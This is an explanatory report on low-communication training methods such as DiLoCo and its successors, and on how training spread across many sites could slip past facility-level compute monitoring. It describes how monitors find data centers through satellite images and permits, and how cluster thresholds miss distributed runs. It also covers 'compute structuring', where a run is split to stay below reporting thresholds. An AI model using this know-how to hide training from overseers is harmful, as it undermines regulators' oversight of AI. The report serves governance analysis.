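# Decentralized low-bandwidth AI training and the monitoring of large computing facilities

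## Why large training runs sit in large facilities, and how monitors find them

Decentralized low-bandwidth training builds one AI model on computers that are far apart and exchange data over slow links, such as household internet connections. Developers of the largest models have mostly packed tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips into one building or campus instead, and joined them with very fast cables. Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on this concentration, because a government can find a campus that draws as much electricity as a city and then ask the owner what runs there. In this report, "facility-level monitoring" means finding and overseeing AI training through the large data centers that host it.

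If scattered machines could do the same work as large facilities, monitoring those facilities would miss some large training runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of more than 100 technical papers, states that many monitoring and regulatory proposals work only while training over the internet stays far behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Epoch AI is a research organization that measures trends in AI and publishes much of the public data on large computing sites.

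### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and the training software measures how wrong the predictions were. The software uses this error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Each training step moves all the weights a short way in that direction, and a large run repeats the process hundreds of thousands of times.

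A gradient from a single sentence would be a poor guide to how to adjust the model, so each step averages the gradients over a batch, a group of examples that the chips process together. Batches in large runs hold millions of tokens.

The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

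The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass through the model takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to the gradient takes about twice as many, or four. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using machines spread over several continents. The rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the same total that Epoch AI reports.

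Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model used as the example below, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training still updates all 671 billion parameters, so the amount of communication depends on the full count.

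No single chip could finish such a run in a useful time, so developers divide the work among many. The simplest method is data parallelism. Several full copies of the model, called replicas, start with identical weights, and each computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch, but at every step each replica has to send and receive a set of numbers as large as the model.

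### Why the chips stay together

The time that exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before the first data arrives.

Epoch AI calculated how bandwidth alone would limit the training of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 if each participant had a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

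DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which takes about 235,000 steps.

At each step, a participant must send one full set of gradients and receive another. Each of the 671 billion parameters has a gradient value, which takes 32 bits at ordinary precision, so the traffic is 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 million bits per second, that takes about 716,000 seconds, or a little over eight days.

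Multiplying the two, 235,000 steps at eight days each come to about 1.9 million days, or some 5,000 years.

The training calculations take far less time than the exchange. Analysts commonly express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 30 percent of its peak would finish the calculations for one DeepSeek-sized step in two to three seconds. The exchange would then take eight days on consumer links.

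Even with a connection of one gigabit per second, about 17 times faster, the run would take roughly 300 years. Sending each gradient value in 8 bits instead of 32 would cut that to under a century. Epoch AI estimates that, under the original assumptions, the largest model that could synchronize in less than ten minutes per step would have about 600 million parameters, around a thousandth of DeepSeek's size. The methods that make training over the internet practical therefore reduce the number of synchronizations, with one after many steps rather than one after every step.

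Inside a data center the problem nearly disappears, because there are thousands of fast links. A single 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about seven minutes to carry the 43 trillion bits. A thousand of them sharing the load equally would take less than half a second.

Latency is a second reason to keep chips close together. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, described its sources in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer. Every intermediate connection adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and light in optical fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes about 20 milliseconds to cover 4,000 kilometers. That delay matters little between replicas that exchange gradients once every few seconds, but it matters much more inside a replica. A 671-billion-parameter model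 does not fit in the memory of one H100, so each copy must be spread over many chips, which pass partial results back and forth many times within one step.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much efficiency a developer loses by spreading training across sites. Transformer infers that the loss must be substantial, since companies keep building giant sites despite the difficulty of finding enough electricity for them. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because these companies also need big sites to serve their customers and would build some of them even if training could happen anywhere.

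### What makes a large facility visible

Concentration also makes the sites hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW) before cooling. The largest sites now draw about forty times that. Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers covered 96 sites in November 2026. The four in the table rank among the largest both by electrical power for computing equipment ("IT power") and by computing capacity.

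| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle, which the AI company Anthropic uses, has the most power, but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt. Together, the 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

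The method behind these figures, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives a fair picture of what facility-level monitoring can do with open sources and no legal powers. The first lead is usually a news report, company announcement or social media post, which analysts follow up with satellite images. In one case, *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Mississippi. The analysts searched Madison County on Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana that they already had on file.

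Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment sits on the roof or the surrounding ground and appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. Diesel backup generators stand in lines along the walls, and an electrical substation is close by.

Cooling equipment also indicates the size of a site, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its dimensions and the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts multiply this capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power. They then convert power into computing capacity based on the type of chip, which is either known or inferred from the owner's recent purchases. At a Google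 building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure that a permit document implied.

Monitors also learn a lot from permits. Backup generators pollute, so in the United States they normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and the planned buildings. For Stargate Abilene, the analysts had six separate estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

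Analysts initially estimated the power of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, impossibly high for the building, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They now believe that 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is accurate enough to rank sites or notice a new one, but would be too coarse to check whether an owner had declared every chip.

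Incomplete coverage is a more serious limit. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. Some of the gap is deliberate, because the project concentrates on big sites, on the United States and on facilities that opened in 2024 or later. Some is harder to close, because many sites below 100 MW get no press coverage, and together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. A standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans visible from above. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and outside the United States permits may not be online at all.

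The method can still work on remote and secretive sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and knowledge of Huawei's chips. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The research firm SemiAnalysis also has a satellite-based model, which it sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand documents should be able to make better estimates than either Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis.

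Monitoring is also easier because few companies own such large facilities. Epoch AI keeps a record of the largest single site by computing capacity. That site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the sites that have held the top place belong to just five companies: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for frontier models, even counting all their locations together.

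### The case for governing computing power

The 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues makes the fullest case for why regulators should care about chips and buildings. It first argues that computing power matters because more of it has reliably produced more capable models, and reports that the amount used for notable systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. It then argues that computing power is unusually easy to govern, for four reasons.

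Computing power is *detectable*, for the reasons just described. It is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset. It is *quantifiable*, unlike the talent of a research team, because chips can be counted and have known speeds. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made.

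Sastry and colleagues argue against regulating only the use of AI, as governments do with most products, because a finished model is much harder to keep track of than a training run. One copy runs on relatively few chips, thieves can steal the weights, and a developer can post them online for anyone to download. During training, a dangerous model still depends on a large amount of hardware that is easy to notice.

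The same paper describes two limits on detection. Owners might put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. More importantly, finding a building does not reveal what happens in it. Most data centers also run ordinary computing work, and separating AI training from the rest would require owners to monitor and report on their customers, which raises privacy concerns. Epoch AI faces the same problem from outside because AI companies rent much of their capacity, and the deals that determine who uses which site are often secret.

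Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training spread over many data centers, or over lower-quality hardware, might undermine detectability if it became viable. Such training threatens detectability more than the other three properties. A chip in a small office can still be counted, its holder can still refuse access to it, and it still comes from a concentrated industry, but it has no substation or large bank of cooling units to reveal its location.

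The paper also recommends that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, largely to protect privacy. Doing so barely weakens monitoring as long as every worrying training run needs a huge site. If such runs could take place on small machines, leaving those machines alone could let the runs go undetected.

### Thresholds on models and thresholds on clusters

Laws that use computing power as a trigger attach it to one of two things, the model or the hardware.

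A model threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which gives the developer additional duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. By the rule of thumb above, DeepSeek V3 falls below both thresholds, and INTELLECT-1 falls below California's by a factor of more than 1,600.

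A cluster threshold instead measures how much computing a set of machines could do, whether or not anyone is training on it. The main example comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which is no longer in force. The order contained thresholds of both kinds. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

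Under the order's interim definition, the machines in such a cluster had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", meaning that any machine could reach any other through a chain of such links. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

At 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size, running at 30 percent of its peak, would need 39 days to reach the order's model threshold of 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent. Colossus 2 has about 22 times the computing capacity of the cluster threshold.

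Under the first two conditions, however, the law covers only concentrated computing. If a company had put 40,000 H100-equivalents in each of two cities and joined them with optical fiber, their combined capacity would have exceeded 10^20 operations per second by more than half, yet neither site would have met the definition. A single warehouse full of chips on slower networking would not have met it either. In 2023 the drafters had good reason to assume that nobody would train a frontier model on such hardware.

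The order's section on cloud computing uses the same wording. That section told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for those models in the Federal Register text required both more than 10^26 operations and training on a cluster that met the three conditions. A foreign customer who spread one run over several smaller sites would have fallen outside the test, however large the run.

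President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* on the legal reference site Counsel Stack. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review all agency policies, rules and other actions taken under the revoked order. Proposals for cluster thresholds have continued since, some as low as 16 H100 chips.

Model thresholds apply to a training run of 10^26 operations whether it uses one site or ten thousand, and a developer who means to comply can work out the total from its own records. If a developer reports nothing, an authority must learn of the run some other way, and a large site is one of the few signs visible from outside. Spreading the hardware across many sites therefore makes a breach harder to notice. A developer can also deliberately divide a run into parts that each stay below a reporting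 threshold, a practice that researchers call compute structuring.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Who spreads out the hardware matters as much as how far apart it is. Writers often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably. The Transformer article, for instance, uses "decentralized" for a large company linking its own data centers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separating the terms, because the two arrangements share technical methods but differ in motive and in what they mean for governance.

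In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, usually because several smaller sites are easier to supply with electricity than one large one. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 MW and cite projections of 5 GW or more by 2030, which is very hard to obtain in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances involved. Companies like these don't have to rely on household connections, because they can lay fiber between their sites or rent some of the large amount of unused fiber already buried in the United States. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers.

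Decentralized training uses machines from many independent owners, usually connected over the public internet. Its supporters want communities to own models collectively, as a counterweight to the biggest technology companies. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1 as their example. Their definition also requires that no central body coordinate the run, which they acknowledge no training protocol had fully achieved. In practice, a startup has typically written the software, chosen the model and organized the contributors. Ownership is therefore the more useful criterion, and "decentralized" here means that the machines belong to many independent owners.

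Training across one company's campuses and training across a volunteer network pose different problems for a monitor. A company that trains across five campuses owns all of them, each is probably large enough to appear in satellite images, and a monitor could cover all five with one request to the head office. A volunteer network may have hundreds of contributors in dozens of countries, none with enough hardware to meet any cluster threshold yet adopted, and its most visible party may be a startup that owns hardly any of the chips.

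## Training that synchronizes rarely

A company linking its own campuses and a startup recruiting volunteers can both have each site train its own replica of a model for a long stretch without communicating, then combine the results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (*DiLoCo*, 2023) adapted it from federated learning, a family of techniques for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. Google researchers have since published two major revisions, one that spreads the network traffic out over time and one that keeps training going when some of the hardware fails.

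### One round of DiLoCo

Suppose that M replicas at M sites all start with the same weights, θ.

Each replica first trains on its own share of the data for H inner steps, where H is typically in the hundreds. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Because the replicas train on different data, their weights diverge, and replica m ends with weights θₘ.

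Each replica then computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

An ordinary gradient points toward greater error, so optimizers subtract it. Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives a pseudo-gradient that also points toward greater error, which lets a second optimizer treat hundreds of training steps as one gradient.

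The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

This is the only communication in the round. Finally, the second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared weights from the start of the round. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum here, which in its common form has two lines:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

The momentum v is a running total of the averages from earlier rounds. The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old rounds fade from that total, and the outer learning rate η sets how far θ moves. Every replica then restarts from the new θ.

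For example, suppose there are two replicas, μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, and a single weight starts at 1.00. After the inner steps, the weight is 0.90 in the first replica and 0.94 in the second. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. The momentum was zero before this round, so v becomes 0.08, and the outer optimizer lowers the weight by 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.061, to 0.939. If the average in the second round is again 0.08, v rises to 0.152 and the weight falls by about 0.087. This step is longer because the average pseudo-gradient had the same sign in both rounds. If instead one replica had raised the weight by 0.05 and the other had lowered it by 0.05, the two changes would have canceled out.

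With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new shared weights would be the average of the replicas' weights, a much older method called federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues found that outer optimizers without momentum performed poorly, as did Adam, which was also unstable. Nesterov momentum gave the best results.

### The 2023 experiment

The first test of DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million parameters, tiny even for its time, on C4, a public dataset of web text. The researchers trained a starting model for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. Eight workers then each trained a copy of it on their own data for another 64,000 steps, synchronizing every 500 steps. The researchers compared the result with three other ways of continuing from the same starting model. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to choosing among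 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Method | Compute and data | Time | Synchronizations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, 8 times the batch | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times the steps | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism with the same compute, although its workers synchronized 500 times less often. A single worker taking eight times as many steps did better than both, but took eight times as long.

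Increasing the interval H from 50 to 1,000 steps cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When the researchers sorted the training text by topic and gave each worker a different cluster, the final model was about as good as when every worker had a random mixture. This matters for training across organizations, whose data may differ in the same way. Skipping the ordinary training at the start raised perplexity by only about 0.1 points.

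By the rule of thumb for training compute, the eight-worker run took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/13,000 of DeepSeek V3's total. The experiment established that the method works, but it was far too small to show how the method performs near the frontier.

In the DeepSeek-sized example, synchronizing every 500 steps reduces the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At eight days each over consumer links, the exchanges would take about 11 years instead of 5,000. That is still far too long, so later work also had to shorten each exchange.

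### Spreading out the traffic

DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H because the sites exchange the same amount of data once every H steps instead of every step. It doesn't reduce peak bandwidth, the speed the link needs during an exchange. When a round ends, every replica must send a full set of pseudo-gradients, which is as large as the model, and all the chips wait until the exchange finishes.

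For a DeepSeek-sized model, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 20 minutes to run 500 steps. Exchanging 43 trillion bits over a link of one gigabit per second (Gbit/s) would then take 12 hours, so the chips would be idle about 97 percent of the time. The link would be idle during the 20 minutes of computing.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to use the link more evenly.

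The first was to divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites synchronize the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic is the same as without fragments, but each burst is half the size. In the paper's main comparison, the model had 24 layers and each fragment had three, so the peak fell by a factor of eight.

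Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for the fragment, takes a few more inner steps, and then merges the result into its weights, which those steps have changed. A mixing factor sets how much of its own progress on that fragment during the transfer the replica keeps, ranging from none of it to keeping all of it and ignoring the other sites. The researchers found that a delay of up to 10 inner steps raised the loss (the measured prediction error) by less than 0.2 percent. They recommended at most five, because longer delays hardly improved chip use, and used a delay of one in their main experiments.

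The third change was to send each value in 4 bits instead of 32. One bit gives the sign and three give the exponent, which preserves the value's rough size but almost no detail. Each site converts the values back to 32 bits before adding them up, so that rounding errors don't accumulate. The researchers saw no loss of quality. Setting many values to zero instead worked noticeably worse in their tests, although a later method, SparseLoCo, gets much of its compression by sending only some of the values.

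The main comparison used a model with 1 billion parameters, two replicas and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, ordinary data parallelism and Streaming DiLoCo both had a loss of 2.45. On three tests of reasoning and common sense, Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two and about two points lower on the third. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, 400 times the roughly 11 terabytes that Streaming DiLoCo exchanged. Most of the saving came from synchronizing only once every 100 steps. By the paper's figures, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism on a 1 Gbit/s link and under nine hours with Streaming DiLoCo. With an unlimited link, either would take just under seven hours.

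Douillard and colleagues also simulated training models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. They estimated that Streaming DiLoCo would keep chips computing 95 percent of the time over links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while data parallelism would need 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for the three sizes. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grows with the model because computing grows faster than communication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but sending one means transmitting only n² numbers, so a larger model gives each transfer more time to finish while the chips compute. The simulations leave out the network inside each data center, and the largest model the researchers actually trained had 4 billion parameters.

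For the DeepSeek-sized model, an exchange at 4 bits per value comes to about 5.4 trillion bits. A 5 Gbit/s link could carry that in 18 minutes, just within the 20 minutes that 10,000 H100-equivalents would need for 500 steps. A household connection would take about 25 hours. Streaming DiLoCo is therefore much better suited to data centers with good commercial connections than to large clusters behind home routers.

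*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only one part of Streaming DiLoCo, the overlap between communication and training, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It left out the fragments and the 4-bit numbers. Google hadn't released its code, so the researchers wrote to the original team to confirm details. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with a delay of five steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The researchers concluded that synchronizing in fragments is crucial to keeping the overlap stable, since otherwise the whole model receives an outdated update at once. This suggests that developers can't assume one component will work without the others, though the experiment didn't test the complete method.

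### Keeping a run going when machines fail

Streaming DiLoCo still requires the replicas to advance in step, so if one site slows down or loses power, the others soon have to wait for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. It mainly addresses hardware failures inside very large runs, but the same problem affects scattered sites, which are more likely to have unreliable links and machines of different speeds.

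In Decoupled DiLoCo, each replica and its chips form a "learner", which trains without waiting for the others. A central program called the syncer holds the shared copy of the model. At every step, each learner sends the syncer a short report of how many steps it has taken and tokens it has processed. When a fragment of the model is due for synchronization, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all the learners. Each learner overwrites its own version when the new fragment arrives and continues training.

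The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. In most of the experiments the quorum was one, so a single working learner was enough to keep the run going. But the syncer could then repeatedly update the model from whichever learner finished first. The team therefore added a short extra wait, called the grace window, to let more learners contribute. Its length depends on the spare time before the result is due back at the learners. If the result is due after two steps of five seconds each, and reaching the quorum and synchronizing take six seconds together, the grace window must be shorter than the remaining four seconds.

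Learners that have done different amounts of work shouldn't count equally. The syncer gives each one the weight

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps),

counted since the learner last received that fragment. The first factor rewards the amount of data processed, and the second rewards large batches, which give more reliable gradients. Suppose that one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, a slower one 12 million in 12 steps, and a third, which has lost half its chips, 12 million in 24 steps. Their weights are in the ratio 24 : 12 : 6, so they contribute 57, 29 and 14 percent of the average.

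The team tested these rules on a mixture of two types of TPU, Google's AI chip. The slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the hardware did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100 percent, but the average score on a set of image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 with no loss of working time.

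The team simulated chip failures, assuming that each chip fails on average once a year, a rate it considered aggressive. At that rate, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. The table gives the simulated share of cluster time spent on useful training, which the paper calls goodput. An "elastic" system can regroup after a failure and continue with fewer chips, while an inelastic one has to stop until it has a full set again.

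| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One learner, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Four learners | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With one elastic learner, every chip stops for tens of seconds while the system regroups, but with sixteen learners only a sixteenth of the chips stop. Each of the sixteen is about as reliable as a separate cluster of 150,000 chips, and the 86 percent at the bottom right is close to the 88 percent for a single elastic learner of that size.

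The cluster of 2.4 million chips was simulated, and the team used on the order of a thousand real ones. It generated a schedule of failures for the simulated cluster and reduced the batch size in the real run whenever the schedule removed chips. This is a reasonable way to study how failures affect the model, but the goodput figures depend on the assumed failure rate and repair times, and a real cluster of that size could fail in ways the schedule doesn't include.

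Decoupled DiLoCo produced models that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, half the compute of INTELLECT-1. Trained by eight learners with failures simulated for a system of 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism with no failures. The results differed more after further training to make the models useful as assistants, with the Decoupled DiLoCo model scoring lower on a test of general knowledge and higher on a test of arithmetic problems.

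Independent learners also make it easier to add hardware for part of a run. The team started with four learners and periodically raised the number to as many as 16, imitating a data center with spare chips at night. A new learner copies the current weights from another learner while the rest continue training. With total compute held constant, the extra learners cut training time to 62 percent of the original, with little change in quality. Data parallelism cut it only to 80 percent, and with smaller additions it was slower than with no extra hardware. A monitor therefore cannot assume that a run has a fixed list of sites.

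It still has a central syncer, which a monitor could in principle look for. But the syncer does simple arithmetic on ordinary processors, so an inventory of AI chips would not reveal it.

### Runs across long distances

The newer Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the bandwidth savings of Streaming DiLoCo. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calculated the link speed needed to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with each step taking one second. Data parallelism would need 198 Gbit/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit values and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit values. If each step took five seconds, the 4-bit version would need 0.17 Gbit/s, which a good household fiber connection could provide.

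Four bits appear to be close to the minimum for simple rounding. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, the 4-bit version's loss was only 0.09 percent higher than the 16-bit version's, but using 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent, and using 1 bit raised it by 83 percent.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States, with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to the company's announcement (Google DeepMind, 2026), the sites used 2 to 5 Gbit/s of long-distance bandwidth, which existing connections between data centers can provide relatively easily. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one building, because each exchange finished within a single computing step.

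Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. According to the paper, this comparison is somewhat contrived because the team did not try to reserve extra bandwidth, which any company planning a large run across sites would do. The result still matters because it comes from a real run, unlike the goodput and bandwidth figures, and shows that one company can train a medium-sized model across a continent without building a special network. All eight learners were Google's own, though, so the experiment did not test coordination among independent owners.

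Longer distances are probably not a serious obstacle. In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported that it had done a training run across two sites about 9,000 miles apart. Light in optical fiber covers that distance in about 72 milliseconds. That delay would hardly affect a method that synchronizes every few minutes or allows seconds for each transfer.

### The cost of adding replicas

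To avoid large facilities altogether, a developer would need many small sites. With DiLoCo, that means using many replicas, for which the evidence is less favorable.

In the 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues varied the number of replicas but kept the number of steps per replica constant, so each extra replica added data and compute. Perplexity was 15.02 with eight replicas, each trained on a different cluster of text, and 14.96 with 64. Using eight times the hardware barely improved perplexity, although the model was so small that it may have had little to gain from more data.

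Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied the question with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how performance changes with model size and other settings. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. An eight-replica run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one from a single-replica run of 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A company or government with spare hardware could easily accept that loss. The loss with thousands of replicas is much less certain.

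Part of the explanation is that the pseudo-gradients of different learners are almost perpendicular to one another, as the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found. Averaging M perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector shorter by a factor of √M. With 16 learners, the average is a quarter as long as each pseudo-gradient, and with 64 it is an eighth as long. The outer optimizer then takes much smaller steps unless someone retunes it whenever the number of learners changes.

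To fix this, the team averaged the lengths and directions of the learners' contributions separately and then combined them, which keeps the update as long as a typical contribution. They applied this to most of the model but kept ordinary averaging for the embedding, the part that turns tokens into numbers. With 16 learners, the change raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight, the gains were smaller. A better averaging rule can therefore recover some of the lost performance, although the 16-learner model still did worse on images than the eight-learner model.

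There is also some evidence that the penalty shrinks as models grow. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, synchronizing every 100 steps was slightly worse than data parallelism for the smallest models, but the loss fell faster with scale. The Decoupled DiLoCo results, all with eight learners, are more mixed:

| Parameters | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data parallelism | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
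|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

On text tests, Decoupled DiLoCo scores slightly below data parallelism with the smallest model and slightly above it with the largest. On image tests it scores lower at all three sizes, and the gap is widest at the middle size. Longer training seems to help more clearly than a larger model does. With 50 times as many training tokens for the 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo overtook data parallelism on both kinds of test. The differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them.

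These results suggest that eight replicas are at worst a modest handicap for models of a few billion parameters. They don't show what happens with many more replicas, which Douillard and colleagues said in 2025 was the question most in need of study.

DiLoCo also sets a minimum size for each site, because every replica is a complete copy of the model. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers for each parameter: the weight and two running averages. DiLoCo adds two more, the shared weight from the last synchronization and the outer momentum, which increases the total by 67 percent. These two can be kept in ordinary computer memory until a fragment needs them, but the first three have to stay in GPU memory. At 32 bits each, those three take about 8 terabytes for a model with 671 billion parameters. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each site would need about 100 of them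 just to hold the weights and running averages.

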